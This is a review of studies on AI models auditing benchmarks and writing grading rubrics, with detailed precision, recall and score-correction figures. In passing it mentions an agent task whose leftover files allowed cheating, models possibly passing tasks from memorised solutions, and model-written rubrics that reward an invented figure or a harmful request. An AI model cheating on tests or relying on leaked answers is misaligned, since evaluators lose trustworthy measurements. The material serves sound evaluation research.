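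Measuring recall requires people who work without seeing the model's flags. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write software documentation, has one model write a rubric and a second model from a different family audit it. The two models debate the rubric until the auditor accepts it or the exchange reaches a length limit. For 21 tasks, the researchers compared the finished rubrics with criteria that the software's maintainers had written independently. The rubrics covered 89.2% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by importance. This is encouraging for sufficiency, but the figure reflects both models' work, so it doesn't show how many gaps the auditor found, and it doesn't measure superfluous criteria.

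### Experts' labels for each kind of defect

The closest later measurement of a checklist validator is *RIFT*, from the data company Snorkel AI. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted rubric defects into eight kinds and had experts label 50 rubrics from five sources. They then gave GPT-5.2 the definitions with examples and asked it which defects each rubric had. Because the experts labeled specific defects, flagging a rubric for the wrong reason no longer counts as a success.

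Qi and colleagues also report how common each defect was in human-written and model-written rubrics, which allows a rough comparison with flagging everything. The estimates below assume that the 50 test rubrics had defects at these rates and came equally from the five sources, two of which are human-written.

| Defect | F1 of GPT-5.2 | F1 for flagging everything (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement has no criterion | 0.69 | 0.58 |
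| A criterion tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Two criteria test the same thing | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Good and bad answers get similar scores | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| The wording is subjective | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| One criterion combines several requirements | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The judge must check facts but has nothing to check them against | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| A padded answer can get full marks | 0.00 | 0.15 |

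The score in the paper's abstract, 0.86 for subjective wording, is the least impressive of the high scores. Nearly three-quarters of the rubrics probably had this defect, so flagging every rubric would have scored about as well. The results for wrong or overly strict criteria and for duplicates are better evidence that GPT-5.2 can detect defects. It also beat the baseline on missing criteria, though by less. It found none of the rubrics that reward padding, but there may have been only about four.

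The experts themselves did not always agree. Their average kappa was 0.64, and any two of them gave the same label 87% of the time for missing criteria and 80% for wrong or overly strict ones. If two people each flag a share p of the rubrics and agree on a share a of all labels, the F1 of one measured against the other is

F1 = 1 − (1 − a) / 2p.

With the shares used for the table, this gives about 0.84 for missing criteria and 0.73 for wrong or overly strict ones. GPT-5.2 thus matched the experts' labels for overly strict criteria about as well as one expert would match another, but fell clearly short of that on missing criteria. The samples are small, and GPT-5.2 also wrote the first draft of the eight categories, which the experts then revised.

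Reading the rubric was a poor way to find facts that the judge couldn't check, with an F1 of 0.44. Qi and colleagues reached 0.72 by having GPT-5.2 apply the rubric to four answers to the same prompt and measuring how much the scores varied. They picked the cut-off that worked best on the same 50 rubrics, which inflates the score, but the result fits the earlier point that some defects appear only when a judge uses the checklist.

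Missing criteria may also be easier to find when the validator can compare answers. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates this comparison for spreadsheet tasks. In its main example, the rubric checks that the correct totals appear in a new column, and all three attempts pass. But one attempt uses a formula, so its totals will update when the data change, while another pastes in fixed values. A validator compares the attempts and finds this difference, which no criterion covers. RubricCraft then repairs the rubric and checks it again. The validator in TRUEBench reads no answers, so it would have to identify the problem of pasted values without an example.

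### A test with every figure reported

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports the share of defects together with precision, recall and F1. Its benchmarks consist of pairs of sentences, not checklists. One sentence in each pair is meant to be more acceptable, and a pair is defective if at most half of the human judges prefer that sentence. In the English set, about 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and 19 pairs (5.5%) were defective.

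Tang and Qu repeatedly set aside some of the human judges as the standard and scored the remaining judges and three language models against them. When the models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the majority of those set-aside judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the defective pairs, while a single person caught 47%. High agreement is easy to achieve here because a validator that accepts every label is right about 94.5% of the time.

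Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised recall to between 38% and 52%, but at most one flag in five was right. Another prompt, the closest to showing a validator a finished checklist, gave the models the intended answer and asked whether native speakers would agree with it. With this prompt, the models found 28% to 40% of the defective pairs. There were only 19 defective pairs, so all of these figures are uncertain, and the planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive. Judging grammar is also a different skill from comparing an instruction with its criteria. Still, the test shows that a validator can score very well on agreement and miss most of the defects.

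The false alarms also tended to fall on harder pairs. Tang and Qu compared the pairs that people supported across the English set and a larger one in Quebec French. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the supported pairs that the main validator flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything the validator flagged raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. A builder who automatically discards flagged tasks may therefore remove good tasks that are hard for models. TRUEBench's annotators reduced this risk by repairing flagged tasks instead.

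## How well do models find faults in whole benchmarks?

A checklist validator like TRUEBench's compares the instruction with the criteria. Tasks for AI agents, which are models that work with files and programs over many steps, have more parts that can be inconsistent with each other. Besides the instruction, such a task usually has a reference solution, a script that tests the agent's output, and a computing environment with its own software and data. An auditor reads all of these together. Its reports can be easier to confirm than a complaint about a vague criterion, because the inconsistency may be between two lines of code.

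### Cross-checking the four parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* presents BenchGuard, an auditor that researchers at the University of Washington and the company Phylo released in April 2026. For each task, BenchGuard puts the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and a description of the environment into a single prompt. The prompt takes a language model through six phases:

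1. Work out from the instruction what the output should be.
2. Follow the reference solution line by line, and check that it uses the right files, method and output format.
3. Check that the evaluation script tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for missing information, contradictions and impossible demands in the instruction.
5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems in the environment.
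6. Merge reports that have the same cause, split reports that have several, and write the final list.

One task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, asks for an ordered list of drugs with "one SMILES per line". SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. But the evaluation script looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction will fail and one that writes names may pass. In phase 1, the model should record that the output is a list of SMILES strings. In phase 3, it should detect that the script searches for a name.

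The model might report this problem twice, once as a fault in the script and once as a contradiction in the instruction. Phase 6 prevents this with a "one-fix test", which treats two reports as the same defect if a single repair would resolve both. Here, the builder could resolve both by making the script look for SMILES strings or by making the instruction ask for names.

A checklist validator could catch a mismatch like this one, which resembles a criterion that checks for English when the instruction asks for Korean. In another ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction names the file "ecg_1000hz.csv" but the reference solution reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". A checklist validator could not catch that fault because it does not see the reference solution. BenchGuard also prompts the model to question the reference solution, whereas TRUEBench's validator has to accept the facts in the criteria.

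To avoid false alarms, Phase 4 doesn't treat an instruction as defective for omitting information the agent can find itself, such as the column names in a data file. But the agent cannot discover that the reference solution adjusted its analysis for sex, so the instruction has to include that detail. When a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the prompt tells the model to attribute it to the instruction. Incomplete instructions were the most common type of finding for every model the researchers tried, probably in part because of this rule.

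Each finding comes with a severity, the lines it relies on, a proposed repair and a confidence score between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings that score below 0.3. The researchers warn that the scores are not calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that four out of five such findings are real defects.

### What BenchGuard found and missed

ScienceAgentBench's developers and nine subject experts had reviewed its 102 tasks in several rounds, but BenchGuard still found 12 defects, some of which made a task impossible. The developers confirmed all 12. This is good evidence that a model-based auditor can find problems that careful people overlook.

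However, the 12 defects can't show what share of all defects BenchGuard finds, because they came from the auditing process itself. They are more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12, and four other models found seven each. When the researchers also gave the models a program that an agent had written for the task, Opus found 11 and GPT-5.4 found 10, up from seven. Such a program shows how someone who hasn't seen the reference solution might read the instruction.

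BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer test. Experts had rechecked 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and BenchGuard's researchers split the revisions into 24 issues. Phylo, a company involved in both projects, published the revised subset, but the researchers state that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard. The researchers used a language model to match findings to issues and checked its exact matches by hand.

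| Auditor | Issues matched exactly, of 24 | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

The paper's abstract reports that the models found 83.3% of the issues experts had fixed (20 of 24), counting an issue as found if any of the five models found it. The best single model found 54.2%, and at least three models agreed on only 11 issues. A builder who ran only the best model, once, would therefore miss nearly half of the issues, and one who ran a weaker model would miss more.

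Running all five models costs less than $15, but someone then has to read 383 findings, many of them repeats. That is about 19 findings for every issue recovered, compared with five for Opus alone. The researchers went through the 272 findings that did not even partly match an expert's revision. Only 24 pointed to a strong possible inconsistency, and these described five distinct problems. In one, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this, but the experts had not changed it. Most of the other findings were general complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had.

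About a third of the output pointed to a plausible defect, counting those 24 and the 111 findings that at least partly matched a revision. Reviewing the unmatched findings took less than an hour because each one cites its evidence. With review this quick, a builder can tolerate many false alarms, as long as a person reads the findings before anyone changes or deletes a task.

### An auditor that explores the files itself

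*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool released in May 2026 that uses two agents. The first, the collector, starts from the benchmark's name and web address. It downloads the code, data and paper, then writes and runs a program that records, in a standard form, each task's instruction, its expected answer, and where to find its tests and other files. It also leaves notes on how the scoring works.

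The second agent, the auditor, opens the files with ordinary command-line tools and follows up what it finds, whereas BenchGuard's model receives all the material in one prompt. The auditor starts a fresh session for each task. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main audit, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task.

To rate a task, the auditor imagines giving the instruction, but not the tests, to five competent developers. It then chooses a severity:

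- 0 means no issue. Most of the developers could tell what a passing answer requires.
- 1 means a minor issue. A developer could work out what the tests expect, but only with deliberate effort, such as consulting documentation.
- 2 means a major issue. Expertise can't make up for the missing or contradictory information, or the tests check the wrong thing.

For example, an instruction may require the agent to study a project's history with git when the environment has neither git nor the history. A task that is clear but very hard should get 0.

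In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of an agent's attempt and the test results, which can reveal problems that occur only when the task runs. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major flag was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of what trajectory mode rated as major. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as support for static mode, but it also means that nearly half of trajectory mode's major flags depend on the choice of mode.

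Wang and colleagues also ran their auditor on BenchGuard's two test sets, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same scoring. It matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13, and both tools matched 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. The two-issue difference is too small to show that exploring the files is better. Exploring the files also costs more than running BenchGuard, which cost about $0.12 per task with Opus.

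### What the figure of 25.7% measures

In static mode, Auto Benchmark Audit examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major flags ranged from 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% for safety benchmarks.

These are rates of flags, not of confirmed defects. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major flags by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. For 30 minor flags, the figures were 63% and 83%. If the precision for major flags held across all tasks, about 19% to 23% of tasks would have correct flags.

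The results for the reviewed flags, which came from 12 prominent benchmarks, may not hold for all 8,819 tasks with major flags, many of which belong to benchmarks that far fewer people use. In PrefCleanBench, the auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks, and in ClinBench it flagged 195 of the 200 it examined. Each of these benchmarks may have one real flaw that affects almost every task, or the collector may have got the format wrong and caused the auditor to report the same false problem repeatedly. Checking even a few tasks from each would show which explanation is right.

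The flag rate also doesn't measure how many defects the auditor missed. Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, offers some evidence on this. Its maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate issues that those fixes addressed. Their auditor, using Opus 4.6 in trajectory mode, found 14 of them (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches.

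For example, one task has the agent install Windows 3.11 in an emulator, and the test requires a control channel at a fixed location that the instruction doesn't specify. The auditor found that problem but missed one in another task, where leftover installation files made it possible to cheat.

Of the auditor's 24 findings on the tasks in the maintainers' proposal, 58.3% strictly matched a fix and 70.8% matched at least partly. These figures probably understate its precision, because the maintainers had not fixed every defect. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 more findings, on seven tasks outside the proposal, and judged eight to be right and one partly right. The auditor therefore found most of the known defects and most of its reports were sound, but the samples are small and the tool's own developers judged the second set.

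These results are harder to interpret for written criteria like TRUEBench's. Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, such as creative writing, because their auditor needs a test or a known answer to compare with the instruction. The 25.7% and 73% figures therefore don't cover such grading. Two experts may disagree about whether the criterion "is the questionnaire helpful?" is too vague, whereas anyone can confirm that a script looks for a drug name.

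Some of the benchmarks they kept are closer to checklists. AgentIF, which tests how well models follow instructions in agent applications, had major flags on 93 of 200 tasks, but the manual review did not include it. BIXBench uses language models to judge some answers. GPT-5.4 reported seven cases in which that judge was tied too closely to one way of solving the task, while BenchGuard's other four models reported none. Either GPT-5.4 raised false alarms or the others missed a type of defect that matters especially when a judge applies written criteria. For such criteria, the modest F1 score of TRUEBench's validator is a safer guide than the results on code.

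### Does removing flagged tasks correct a score?

Wang and colleagues recalculated public rankings without the flagged tasks. The average score rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures appear to be percentage points. The researchers present the rises as evidence that flawed tasks distort measurements of what models can do.

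Removing tasks that reject correct answers would raise scores, but so would removing sound tasks that are merely hard, as happened when Tang and Qu deleted the sentence pairs their validator had flagged. We therefore can't tell from the rise alone which kind of task was removed.

Which tasks the auditor examines also matters. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and 15 of the 100 are flawed. Of those 15, the model fails 10 and passes five.

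| Tasks removed | Passed / remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| the 10 flawed tasks that the model failed | 60/90 | 66.7% |
| all 15 flawed tasks | 55/85 | 64.7% |
| all 15 flawed tasks and 10 sound ones that the model failed | 55/75 | 73.3% |

If people examine only the failures, they remove 10 tasks but leave five undeserved or doubtful passes in the score, which ends up two points too high. The last row shows the effect of false alarms on hard tasks, which can be larger.

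In general, let the model pass P of N tasks, and let a be the number of flawed tasks it failed and b the number it passed. Auditing only failures gives P / (N − a), which can never be lower than the original score. Auditing everything gives

(P − b) / (N − a − b),

which is lower than the original score if the model passed a larger share of the flawed tasks than of all tasks. If the model in the example had passed 10 of the flawed tasks and failed five, the full audit would lower its score to 50/85, or 58.8%. The audit of failures would raise it to 60/95, or 63.2%, and so move it in the wrong direction.

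Models can pass flawed tasks for several reasons. The tests may be too lenient, like a checklist that is missing a criterion. The model may correctly guess which of two readings of the task the tests check for, or it may have seen the reference solution in training.

Wang and colleagues consider part of this problem, which is that the auditor can see in trajectory mode whether the agent failed, and so might flag tasks only to explain away failures. On most of the benchmarks they audited in both modes, the auditor also flagged a sizeable share of tasks that the agent had passed, which suggests that it was not only explaining away failures. Sometimes this share was larger than in static mode.

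This rules out the simplest form of the bias, but a weaker form could remain. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks and passes 60, and the auditor flags 20 of the failures and six of the passes. Almost a quarter of the flags are on passed tasks, yet the auditor flags failures at five times the rate of passes. Some difference is expected, since flawed tasks cause failures. Experts could test whether the difference is too large by reviewing flagged tasks without knowing the agent's result, then comparing the auditor's precision on passes and failures.

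Wang and colleagues manually checked 25 major flags from the trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified and judged 92% of them strictly right. If the other major flags are as accurate, removing the tasks that have them mostly removes real defects. Doing so raises the leading systems' scores by only about five points. This estimate is better supported than the rise of 9.9%, which evidently includes the removal of tasks with minor flags. Those flags were less often right, and a developer could still work out what the tests require in those tasks.

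The effect on rankings is also smaller than it looks. Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified leaves the top three systems in the same places. One system rises eight places and another falls eight, but their scores are then only half a point apart.

Repairing faulty tasks avoids having to decide which ones to drop. The ScienceAgentBench team fixed the problems BenchGuard had found and published scores for several small models before and after the fixes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports that four of the five scores rose, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and one fell by 1.9. Scores can fall because a repaired grading script can also reject answers that had passed by mistake.

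### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks that use real changes to open-source software. In each task, a model must write code that passes hidden tests. Models had quite different roles in the two audits.

In the first audit, people found the defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. o3's results determined which tasks were reviewed, but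 o3 did not look for defects itself. OpenAI also used GPT-5, to test whether other models had memorised the tasks.

The 59.4% therefore applies to tasks on which a strong model struggled. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. The flaws it reports are mainly tests that reject correct answers, either because they require a particular implementation or because they check for features the description leaves out. Tests that accept incomplete answers would be more common among the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so an audit designed this way is likely to miss them.

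OpenAI chose the tasks based on o3's failures, so later models may have passed some of the flawed ones. It reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled that a certain parameter had been added to the software around a particular version. The tests require that parameter, but the description doesn't explicitly specify it. Dropping the flawed tasks would therefore remove some of GPT-5.2's passes as well as failures.

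The engineers' results also provide a check on Auto Benchmark Audit. In static mode, Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged 21 of the 500 tasks as having major faults and 36 as having minor ones. It missed at least 25 of the 82 tasks that the engineers considered flawed, even if all 57 it flagged were among them. The two groups used different standards, but a low flag rate on a coding benchmark does not prove that the tasks are sound.

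For the second audit, in July 2026, OpenAI used models as auditors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter read the instructions, models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

- Agents based on Codex, its coding tool, examined each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, and counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
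- Five engineers examined each task and formed a judgment before they looked at the automated analysis. They counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

87% of the filter's flags were right by the engineers' standard. The researcher working with the agents was more cautious about rejecting tasks and passed at least 49 that the engineers rejected. The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete solutions through, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. This suggests that agents are weaker at noticing what a test fails to check, which is the same kind of problem as a missing criterion.

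OpenAI looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones, so this audit is better balanced than the first. But only the 286 flagged tasks received a thorough review. If 10% of the other 445 were also broken, the share of broken tasks by the engineers' standard would rise from 34% to about 40%. The filter's input also included models' attempts at the tasks, which could have made it more likely to flag tasks that models failed.

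Models pass many of the broken tasks, judging by OpenAI's figures. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With all 249 removed, its score could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 105. Without results for each task, we can't tell whether the correction would raise or lower the score. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, but it didn't publish a corrected score.

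### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A program checks the model's final answer against an answer key. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but waited for a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

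The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the three easier tiers, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and seven removals in the hardest tier. These 147 problems are 42% of the benchmark, which was written by experts. Epoch had originally put the error rate at 7%, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

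According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Removing hard problems can explain little of this rise, because Epoch corrected 135 of the 147 problems and kept them. A rise is also to be expected, because a model passes a problem with a wrong key only if it gives the same wrong answer, which should seldom happen by chance. This means b, as defined above, is probably small, so even an audit that concentrated on failures would distort the scores less here than on SWE-bench Pro.

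The exception would be a model that had learned the wrong answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems it lists in the easier tiers. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in those tiers that OpenAI has solutions to and 42% of those that Epoch held back. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that the model had seen the solutions.

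Epoch's notices don't show how accurate the auditor was. Epoch doesn't name the models, give the number of flags that people rejected, or separate the errors that models found from those that people found. Epoch changed a larger share of the problems than was flagged in May, so either later automated checks or the human reviewers must have found errors missing from the first count.

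## What errors appear when models write the criteria?

People wrote the checklists for TRUEBench and ComplexConstraints, but expert time is expensive, so many builders now have a model write the criteria. A validator also writes criteria when it proposes one to fill a gap, so its suggestions may contain the errors models make in this task.

In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (2023), Li, Cui and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo propose evaluation criteria for three standard tests and 252 everyday instructions. Three researchers then reviewed these criteria. For a request to briefly describe period dramas, the model proposed coherence, accuracy, language, creativity and tone. The reviewers kept coherence, revised accuracy, deleted the other three and added conciseness.

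For the everyday instructions, the reviewers deleted 79% of the criteria, and missing ones made up less than 1% of the total. On the standard tests, they deleted between 32% and 75%, and at most 3% were missing. The main fault in 2023 therefore seemed to be unnecessary criteria, though a criterion as broad as "accuracy" leaves little to be missing. Later studies used narrower criteria and found many more omissions.

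### The kinds of error

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares an expert-written rubric with a model-written one for a user's question, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks only the arithmetic, using whatever rate the answer assumes. Under the model's rubric, an answer that made up a rate of 3% passed, and one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no figure.

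Models also add requirements that the user never stated. Another user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into a MongoDB one. The model's rubric required a specific library, JSqlParser, and a specific programming pattern, though the user had mentioned neither. It omitted the experts' first point, that to be honest, an answer must say that covering all cases is unrealistic. Under this rubric, the answer that said so failed, and a partial converter presented as handling everything passed.

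*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes an example with both generic and duplicate criteria. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria are specific. For instance, the answer should advise her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. In the rubric written by Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, one criterion rewards acknowledging uncertainty "where appropriate", which almost any fluent, cautious answer does, and two others both reward guidance on contacting emergency services.

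Generic rubric criteria make it harder to tell good answers from poor ones. Dhole and Agichtein compared physicians' answers with deliberately poor ones, which a model had written to fit the rubrics of unrelated questions. The judges often marked both answers as meeting broad criteria, so many comparisons were tied.

Criteria based on a literal reading of a request can be clear and specific but still useless. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a fluent Spanish speaker who asks to improve their Spanish. A checklist that requires beginners' vocabulary would fail an answer that corrected a few unidiomatic phrases, even though that answer would help this user more. The example is part of their advice to human authors, not a case of a model writing such criteria.

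*RubricBench* documents cases where models read a request literally when writing its rubric. When a request asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body, the model's rubric rewarded an answer for supplying every detail and had no criterion for refusing. On the benchmark's safety tasks, judges using model-written rubrics preferred the same answer as people in 25% to 39% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges using the experts' rubrics agreed with people in 89% to 95% of cases.

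The rubric for the woman in labour also contains a correctness error. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets. The rubric gives −5 points for a criterion that begins "Avoids suggesting any home management", so a safe answer meets the criterion and loses five points. All five negative criteria are reversed in this way. They add up to −17 and the positive ones to +17, so an answer that does everything right scores zero. A validator could find this error without seeing any answers. The same mistake may be common. Across 300 health questions, physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 under rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

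### How much do these errors cost?

*RubricBench* has 1,147 comparison pairs, each with an instruction, two answers and a human verdict on which answer is better. For each instruction, two experts independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. A model then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the experts' rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human verdict.

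| Judge | Experts' rubric | Its own rubric | Gain from experts' rubric, in points | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
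| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as 27%, but it is a difference in percentage points. Average accuracy across the seven judges rises from 56.2% to 82.6%, which is about 26 points, or a relative increase of 47%.

The errors come mainly from the model-written rubrics, since people who used them also judged poorly. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human judges matched the original verdicts 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83% with the experts' rubrics to 54% with its own.

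The 26-point gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. They also kept pairs on which judge models had made at least two reasoning errors, which selects for cases that models misunderstand. This selection helps explain why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The experiment is strong evidence that experts write better criteria for hard cases.

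More computation did not close the gap between model-written and expert rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Adding rounds of refinement took Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%, and GPT-4o-mini declined slightly. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each expert rubric. The repeated attempts evidently did not produce the requirements that mattered. But they gave the model no new information about the task, so the result does not rule out improvement from showing it other answers or rubrics.

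### Is an unmatched criterion an error?

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics generated by five methods with the experts' criteria. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. One method, OpenRubric, generated about 15 criteria per task. About 11 of them matched none of the experts' criteria, and the rest covered less than half of the experts' list.

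*RubricBench* calls the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", but a criterion can be valid without appearing in the reference. The senior reviewer kept only criteria that reflected a consensus, which could have excluded valid ones that only one expert thought of. A generated criterion also counts as matched only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as one of the experts' criteria. If it combines two of theirs, it counts as unmatched, and both of theirs may count as missed. A language model did the matching and agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

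*RubricBench* also reports a second analysis, which suggests that many unmatched criteria may be optional rather than invented. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, on a scale from 1 (invented or irrelevant) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the experts'. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 and 3.83. The rater is a model and may make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the criteria, but 17.9% is far below the unmatched share of 54% or more. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an optional criterion can still cause a good response to fail.

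Comparing the rankings that rubrics produce avoids some of these problems. *GenRubric* (2026) does this for 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and research. Eight models answer each question, a judge scores their answers with both the generated and the expert rubric, and the researchers check whether the two rubrics put the answers in the same order. A valid criterion that the experts left out counts against the generated rubric only if it changes the order. *Rubricon* (2026) also uses rankings and adds a test against human preferences that needs no expert rubric.

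Rankings still depend on the reference when the standard is an expert rubric. *Rubricon* reviewed many expert rubrics before choosing its datasets, and excluded many datasets as a result. Disagreement with an expert rubric can therefore mean the expert made the mistake.

### Does retrieval help?

For each new question, *RubricRAG* searches a collection for similar questions and shows the model their expert-written rubrics as examples to follow when writing criteria. Dhole and Agichtein tested this mainly on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and showed the model 20 examples at a time.

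They measure three kinds of error using a similarity score between 0 and 1 for any two criteria, and a threshold τ. For a reference rubric of m criteria and a generated one of n criteria:

- Missed = (reference criteria whose best match in the generated rubric scores below τ) / m
- Unmatched = (generated criteria whose best match in the reference scores below τ) / n
- Redundancy = (pairs of generated criteria that score above τ) / (n(n − 1)/2)

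In the abbreviation task, the reference has three criteria: the answer must shorten the phrase, use only letters from the original and keep the same language. Suppose a model writes four: the answer must be shorter than the phrase, condense the phrase, explain each letter and keep the same language. The model omits the rule about using only letters from the original, so the missed rate is 1/3. The requirement to explain each letter isn't in the reference, so the unmatched rate is 1/4. The first two generated criteria mean the same thing, so one of the six pairs of generated criteria is redundant.

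With a threshold of 0.2, retrieval reduced the first two errors and increased the third:

| | Without examples | With retrieved rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Unmatched | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Redundant pairs | 12.6% | 17.0% |

The absolute unmatched rates mean little because they depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, only 8.7% of the criteria written without examples count as unmatched. The comparison between methods is more reliable, since retrieval lowered the unmatched rate at both thresholds.

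The rise in redundancy is larger than it may look, because a rubric of 12 criteria has 66 pairs, so a rate of 17% means about 11 overlapping pairs. For the woman in labour, the rubric written with retrieval gives ten points for advising transfer to a better-equipped facility, gives ten more for explaining that complications require rapid transfer, and deducts ten for failing to stress transfer. An answer that omits transfer therefore scores 30 points lower than one that meets all three criteria, on a rubric with a maximum of 57. The physicians' rubric also rewards advice on transfer more than once and penalises its absence, so the model may have learned this repetition from the examples.

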